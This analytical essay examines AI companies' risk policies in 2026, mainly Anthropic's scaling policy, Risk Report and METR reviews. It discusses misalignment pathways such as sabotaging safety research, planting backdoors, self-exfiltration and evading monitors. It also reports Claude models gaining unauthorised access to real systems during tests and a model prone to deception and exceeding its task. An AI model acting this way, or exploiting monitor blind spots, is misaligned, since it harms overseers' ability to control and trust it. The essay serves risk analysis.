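Until February 2026, Anthropic had an absolute limit on risk. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards would keep risks "below acceptable levels". The limit applied however useful a model was and whatever other companies did.

Version 3 dropped that rule. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective 8 July, explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. The total risk depends on several developers. If one pauses while others continue without strong safeguards, the least careful companies determine how fast AI develops, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic wrote that this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for.

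Anthropic's policy now separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the industry. Anthropic recommends that a developer make a "strong argument" for safety once a model reaches any of four capability thresholds. For example, if a model could help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, the developer should argue that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet this standard but doesn't guarantee it. For models that could automate AI research, it doesn't promise to meet the recommended standard.

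A strong argument is a kind of safety case, but the policy sets no level of confidence for it. "Significantly more likely" is also open to interpretation. If the yearly chance of a catastrophic biological attack were 1 in 1,000 without the model, a 10 percent increase would add 1 in 10,000, which equals the yearly limit used in earlier examples. Reviewers could disagree about whether that increase is insignificant or unacceptable.

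Anthropic's policy also requires it to publish a Risk Report every three to six months explaining whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. Weighing benefits against risks is closer to the expected-harm criterion than a fixed limit is, but the policy doesn't require a common unit for benefits and harms or any extra weight for the worst outcomes. It reserves the term "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence. Anthropic covers the lower statutory thresholds, such as California's, in separate documents.

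The blogger thezvi objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that a policy comes down to trust if it is built on flexibility and strong arguments and the company can change it at any time. Anthropic changed two of its four thresholds within months. In April, one threshold in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) applied to models that could significantly help expert-backed teams make weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. Since May, it has applied to models that could substitute for one of the few hundred leading specialists such a team would otherwise need. The new threshold includes less extreme weapons, comparable to COVID-19, but covers fewer kinds of help in making them.

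The threshold for automating AI research also became harder to reach. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI doubles the rate of progress. Doubling means two years' progress in one, so if a measure of capability normally grows ninefold each year, it would have to grow 81-fold in a year to reach the threshold. In April, progress had to be double the rate expected without significant help from AI. By July, it also had to be double the fastest rate Anthropic had sustained without such help. If that rate were twelvefold a year, the threshold would rise from 81-fold to 144-fold.

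Anthropic may have had good reasons for both changes, since a threshold written before anyone has seen the models can easily be in the wrong place. But setting a threshold in advance protects against wishful thinking, and a company loses most of that protection if it changes the threshold as its models approach it. thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects laboratories to find a way around any threshold crossed by a model that seems harmless, and to act cautiously with a plainly dangerous model even if it falls short of a threshold. If so, the written rules matter less than the people applying them, though thezvi thinks both Anthropic and OpenAI have made good release decisions so far.

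### Marginal risk as a reason to proceed

Under the new policy, Anthropic may go ahead even if AI poses a high risk across the industry, partly on the grounds that its model adds little to that risk. It must then publish a comparison with competitors' models and safeguards, explain how the comparison affected its assessment, describe the benefits of continuing, and report what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. The company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints some directors, must both approve. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model's absolute risk is significant, even if its marginal risk is small.

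Whether a release seems justified can depend on whether a company counts total harm and benefit or only what its own release adds. In an invented example, two companies have similar models. One release would do 145 units of expected harm and bring 100 units of benefit. Two releases would do 150 units of harm, because attackers need only one model, and bring 110 units of benefit, because most users also need only one. If the first company is certain to release, the second adds 5 units of harm and 10 of benefit by following, so releasing is better than holding back by 5 units.

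The second company would badly overstate its case if it compared the full 100 units of benefit with the 5 units of marginal harm, because users who could get nearly the same help from the rival gain little from a second model. Anthropic's policy calls for an account of benefits but doesn't explicitly require the company to count them in the same way as the harm.

In this example, the public is 40 units worse off if both companies release than if neither does. Neither company can improve matters by withdrawing alone. But if both are holding back, the first release would do 45 units of net harm, so an agreement to wait could hold between companies that cared only about the public. Real companies also earn money from their models, so they may need regulators to enforce such an agreement.

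In this example, a company that doesn't know what its rival will do should release only if it is at least 90 percent sure that the rival will too. Below that, the possible loss of 45 units outweighs the possible gain of 5. Anthropic's policy nearly reverses this burden of proof. It commits the company to delay a model, if necessary, until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only if the model crosses the threshold for automating AI research and the company has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. Anthropic remains free to pause in other cases, and says it would strongly consider doing so.

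### The August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published on 14 August 2026, contains the company's most detailed argument about a tail risk. Its longest chapter is about misalignment, in which a model acts in ways that a fully informed, reasonable person would find unethical, illegal or clearly objectionable. The chapter mainly covers Mythos 5 and Model 2, a somewhat more capable model that Anthropic uses only internally.

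Anthropic defines the risk as the total expected catastrophic harm that misaligned computations would cause with safeguards in place. It identifies eight pathways to such harm. A model could sabotage safety research by broadly holding back effort or undermining particular projects. It could help misaligned successors by hiding backdoors in code or poisoning their training data. It could copy itself to outside computers or keep running inside the company without permission. It could also undermine research at other AI developers or decisions in major governments.

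For harm through these pathways that nobody deliberately engineered, the report distinguishes three kinds of misalignment. One is already known. Another is unknown, severe and pervasive, meaning that it would show up across many situations. The third is unknown and severe but appears only in particular contexts. For each kind:

risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

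The total risk is the sum for the three kinds, plus the risk from any pathway not on the list and the risk that someone engineers misalignment on purpose. This is an expected-harm calculation in form, and its last factor makes it a calculation of residual risk. But the claims that fill it in are verbal:

| Kind of misalignment | Claim about its likelihood or harm | Claim that safeguards would prevent a catastrophe |
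|---|---|---|
| Known | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Expected harm is low | Likely |

Most of these claims depend on the further claim that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to plan and carry out harmful actions without detection by the company's monitoring. The evidence is that the models are poor at reasoning without writing their thoughts down and at disguising what they do. If the models lack this ability, Anthropic can treat the absence of observed sabotage as evidence that there is none. The report acknowledges that many of the other claims also fail if the models do have it.

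Part of the argument that safeguards would work is that a model would probably need many attempts to do serious damage. Many of those attempts would happen where the company monitors, and detecting one would be enough for the company to respond. If monitoring had a 20 percent chance of catching each attempt, it would catch at least one of ten independent attempts 89 percent of the time, but it would catch a single decisive attempt only 20 percent of the time. Repeated attempts would also raise the chance of detection much less if the monitoring had a blind spot that hid them all.

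thezvi accepts the formula as an accounting identity but doubts that anyone can use it, because nobody can measure the terms. The most serious objection concerns pervasive misalignment. If it existed, it would already have escaped every test and monitor, so the company should be less confident that its safeguards would stop the harm. The last factor in the formula has to be estimated for a world in which the earlier safeguards have failed. Anthropic goes some way towards this by calling success there only "somewhat likely".

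thezvi also rejects the claim that the eight pathways are sufficient. They concentrate on deliberate sabotage and leave out harm that a model does incidentally while pursuing some other goal. Failures at OpenAI that led to a hack of Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, are evidence that a laboratory can underestimate this kind of risk. Dealing with eight listed dangers is also weak evidence about a ninth, because the company designed its safeguards with the eight in mind.

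### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment "very low" in February and raised the rating to "low" in August. According to thezvi, the argument by itself still led to "very low", but Anthropic chose the higher rating because it had become less certain. This adjustment is sensible because, as Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg showed, when an argument concludes that a risk is small, the chance that the argument is flawed can contribute far more to the total risk than the argument's own estimate.

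The ratings would be more useful if readers knew what they meant in numbers. Anthropic (2026) said that the new reports "quantify risk", but the company has explained its scale in words. In 2025, it argued that sabotage risk from its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models was "very low but not negligible". According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), this meant that the models did not pose a significant risk of actions that would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe, but "significant" is also vague.

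Readers can put very different numbers into the same sentence. Take the claims about pervasive misalignment. One reader might interpret "very unlikely" as 1 in 100 and "somewhat likely" to be prevented as 60 percent, and might think that such misalignment would lead to an attempted catastrophe one time in ten:

0.01 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.0004

Another might choose 1 in 10,000, 80 percent and one time in 1,000:

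0.0001 × 0.2 × 0.001 = 0.00000002

The first reader gets a probability of 1 in 2,500 and the second gets 1 in 50 million. If both figures are for one year, the first is four times the illustrative limit of 0.0001 and the second is one five-thousandth of it. The two readers could therefore accept all of Anthropic's claims and still disagree about whether to release the model.

Verbal ratings also make errors hard to notice. The system card for Mythos 5, which describes the model and its tests, rated the model's alignment risk "low" in the summary and "very low" in the main text. Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary to "very low" on 25 June. Less than two months later, the Risk Report rated the risk from a group of models that included Mythos 5 as "low". Somebody would probably have caught the discrepancy in the system card sooner if the summary had given one in a million and the main text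 one in a billion.

Anthropic could publish a probability range for each verbal rating. It might object that precise figures would be invented, and that a verbal rating is more honest when so little is known, but it could give a range without claiming precision. If "low" meant anything between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000 a year, a regulator could see that part of the range exceeded its limit. An outside reviewer could also dispute the top of the range, which matters most for expected harm.

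### Safeguards that were switched off

The August report revealed that a safeguard Anthropic had relied on in February had been missing for some users. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company ran 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months without the filters that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic, which had not noticed the gap earlier, revised its February verdict for the worse, although *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the document, notes that the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons was still rated no higher than "low".

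The likely harm depends on what the contractors asked. If one exchange in a million had produced dangerous instructions, there would have been 133 such answers. With the one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe per answer used earlier, the expected number of catastrophes would be 0.000133, which is above a yearly limit of 0.0001. If only one exchange in 1,000 touched on a relevant subject, and only those could fail, the expected number would be 1,000 times lower. Contractors are also easier to identify than anonymous users, which should deter some misuse.

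The gap matters more as evidence about the safety argument than as a source of harm. A developer may test a filter thoroughly and find that it misses one harmful answer in 10,000. But if the filter is off for 1 percent of harmful requests, it misses at least one in 100 overall, and improving the filter would make almost no difference. The failure rate of a safeguard in use includes the chance that someone has left it off, which tests of the safeguard can't measure.

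Three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic also clarified that red-teamers had tested one key component of its monitoring system, not all of it. The August report describes a case in which unrestricted AI agents had access to sensitive resources without monitoring. An argument that relies on observing many attempts is weaker if some agents can work unobserved.

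Anthropic disclosed these problems itself, as its policy requires for noteworthy deviations from the safeguards it has described. thezvi was sceptical of the reports at first but came to value them because they revealed alarming things the company did not have to disclose. The disclosure doesn't show that Anthropic is less careful than companies that publish less, since another company with the same gap might never have disclosed it.

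### Incidents hidden among millions of transcripts

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic discovered that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents. The search missed some transcripts, which staff found in August while assembling material for METR. These recorded a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

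Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious, a rate of about one in 120 million transcripts. The rate among the 141,000 transcripts in the first search was much higher, about one in 47,000. The overall rate is lower mainly because nearly all the other transcripts came from situations in which such an incident was much less likely or impossible.

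The search found all four known incidents, but this is also limited evidence that it would find unknown ones. Four successes out of four show, with 95 percent confidence, only that it catches at least 47 percent of similar incidents, and it might do worse with incidents that look different. The search still provides far better evidence than a monitoring system that nobody has checked against real failures.

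### METR's reviews

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk assessments, and its access and conclusions have varied. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers a version of the Claude Opus 4.6 assessment that METR received on 3 March. Anthropic had prepared the assessment because ruling out a dangerous level of ability in AI research had become difficult and depended on judgements "more subjective than we would like". METR thought the assessment generally represented the evidence clearly but would benefit from more analysis in places.

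By then, Opus 4.6 had been in public use for nearly four weeks. Serious incidents can go unnoticed for longer than that, even though weeks of deployment add many more uses than any test. The January incident had already happened, and nobody found it until August. Uneventful deployment is even weaker evidence against sabotage, because a model that had planted a backdoor in February to help a successor would look the same in March as one that had not. A few uneventful weeks can rule out failures that are frequent, immediate and easy to see, but not the worst misalignment pathways, which are rare, delayed and hard to detect.

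METR was more critical of Anthropic's February assessment that the catastrophic risk from models automating research and development was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the evidence did not adequately support this. METR reviewed the assessment as it first received it, then wrote an updated review to account for expected changes. METR (2026) recommended that readers use the original review, which lets outsiders see what Anthropic had argued before it received criticism.

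By August, Anthropic rated this risk "low", but was less confident than before because its best tests had become so easy that they no longer distinguished the strongest models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. But METR thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A company that follows a capability threshold must act once a model crosses it, while one that follows an estimate of risk may go ahead because the risk still seems low.

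The terms of each review affect how much readers can rely on it. For this review, Anthropic gave METR a private version of the report and a large amount of other non-public data. Anthropic could remove confidential information, but METR could disclose any removals and whether they mattered to the findings. An earlier review of the misalignment chapter had weaker terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their work in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight. They saw only the internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers changed no conclusions during the company's check.

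A company's right to veto outside reviews can mislead readers even if every published review is genuine. If Anthropic commissioned ten reviews and blocked the three most critical, the other seven would give too favourable a picture. There is no evidence that Anthropic has done this, and the stronger terms of the later review make it harder. Anthropic's policy requires outside review only when a report covers a model past the threshold for automating AI research and the public version of the report omits important information, though the Long-Term Benefit Trust can also ask for a review.

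### OpenAI's two decisions on Astra

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also relies on capability thresholds. In the April 2025 version, a model with "High" ability in a dangerous field needed safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" ability needed them during development as well. Until OpenAI had specified safeguards adequate for a Critical model, it was to halt further development. The safeguards had to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which the company defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Like California's law, the framework quantified the severity of harm but not its probability.

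When Astra reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, OpenAI strengthened its safeguards and released the model after judging that the remaining risk was acceptable. A follower of maximin would have withheld the model, because no safeguard can remove every chance of a disastrous attack.

OpenAI decided differently about the planned successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which was more likely than earlier models to deceive and to go beyond its task in alignment tests. The two decisions are compatible because the models pose different dangers. Filters and account checks can reduce the danger from a capable model that users may misuse, because the company can test these safeguards separately from the model. A deceptive model is harder to protect against because it may also mislead its testers, which makes the risk both greater and more uncertain.

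OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra shows that the company was prepared to give up a product on safety grounds, which a critic of voluntary frameworks might have doubted. Outsiders can infer little from it about how strict the company's limit is. They would need to know how often models deceived in the tests, and what rate OpenAI would have accepted, to tell whether the standard was high or the model was unusually bad.

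The 2025 framework also allowed OpenAI to consider marginal risk. If another developer released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI could relax its own requirements. It first had to confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Anthropic's newer policy is similar but also requires approval by the board and a separate trust.

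### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind requires safety cases when its models reach certain capability thresholds. In September 2025 it extended this requirement, which had covered only public releases, to large-scale internal use of models that could speed up AI research. The approach covers the pathways to catastrophe that worry Anthropic most, but DeepMind's framework set no maximum probability of catastrophe.

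Meta's 2025 framework used a form of marginal risk. The company would stop developing a model if it would "uniquely enable" one of the framework's listed catastrophes and could not be made safer, and would withhold a model that significantly helped someone towards such a catastrophe. A model that only helped attackers do what they already could would not meet the "uniquely enable" test. This avoids blocking harmless models, but fewer models will meet the test as more companies release dangerous ones.

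xAI came closest to a numerical limit on failures. Under its *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025, a model had to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted queries, such as requests for help with biological weapons. It also had to lie in fewer than half of the cases in MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. These limits have the great advantage that xAI can check them. By the rule of three, 60 clean tests are enough to show a rate below one in 20, while the illustrative limit of one failure in 100 million requires 300 million.

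The limit is five million times that illustrative rate, which makes it loose enough to check easily. If a model answers one restricted query in 20, an attacker has a better than even chance of getting an answer within 14 independent attempts, and a million restricted queries could produce nearly 50,000 answers. Meeting the limit may serve as a basic test that a safeguard works, but it can't show that the risk of catastrophe is small unless something else prevents people from using the answers.

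xAI did rely on something else. In the model card for Grok 4, xAI (2025) reported that the model's biology abilities significantly exceeded those of human experts, yet judged that its models generally posed a low risk of enabling malicious use. It cited existing measures against the spread of weapons. In terms of the chain from use to harm, xAI argued that a failure would seldom lead to an attack. That may be true, but those measures developed when expert knowledge was scarce, and a model that supplies such knowledge removes one of the obstacles on which they depended.

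Most frameworks are too vague for outsiders to predict a decision from them. The frameworks of twelve AI companies scored a median of 18 percent against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. Low scores are understandable in a young field, but they also reflect commitments worded so loosely that it is hard to tell whether a company has kept them. Quantitative limits on the risk itself appear to be very rare. Collman and colleagues found none in the frameworks of the five companies they reviewed, and xAI's numerical limits apply to answers to test queries, not to deaths or catastrophes.

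### Restricted and full release

Anthropic dealt with dangerous abilities in two ways in its 2026 releases. In April, it released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes that model as a "striking leap" on many benchmarks. By June, it was offering a newer model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 was for general use, with safeguards that blocked high-risk tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5 had limited access. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for their September successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, describes the same arrangement.

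Safety training and filters reduce the number of dangerous answers a model gives, while limited access makes each answer less likely to lead to an attack. Suppose the public would make a million dangerous requests a year and a safety-trained model would answer 1 percent of them. It would give 10,000 dangerous answers, or 100 if a filter blocked 99 percent of those. Suppose vetted users would make only 1,000 such requests, all for legitimate work, and the limited-access model would answer every one. If each of those answers were 1,000 times less likely to lead to an attack than an answer to a member of the public, together they would carry the same risk as one public answer. In this example, the limited-access model gives ten times as many dangerous answers as the filtered public model but carries one-hundredth of the risk.

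That result depends on the vetting. A criminal who stole one vetted account could use the model without its main protections, as often as the account allowed. Restricted release therefore lowers the average risk but concentrates the remaining risk in a few accounts. The contractor exchanges are a warning because they too were an exception to the normal safeguards for a limited group. Anthropic would need to monitor its vetted users closely, even though it has the most reason to trust them.

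Full release with filters, by contrast, exposes the model to far more people looking for a way around the filters, and a successful method can spread quickly. It also loses some of the model's benefit, because a filter strict enough to stop an attacker will block some biologists and security researchers. Offering both forms of release recovers part of that benefit.

Neither form of release does much about the misalignment risks in Anthropic's formula. The company considers catastrophic harm from misalignment less likely in outside use than inside Anthropic, where models work on safety research and on their successors. Model 2 scored 62.8 percent on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3 percent for Mythos 5, according to thezvi. Keeping Model 2 from the public prevents customers from misusing it, but leaves the more capable model inside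 Anthropic, where the company thinks misalignment could do the most damage.
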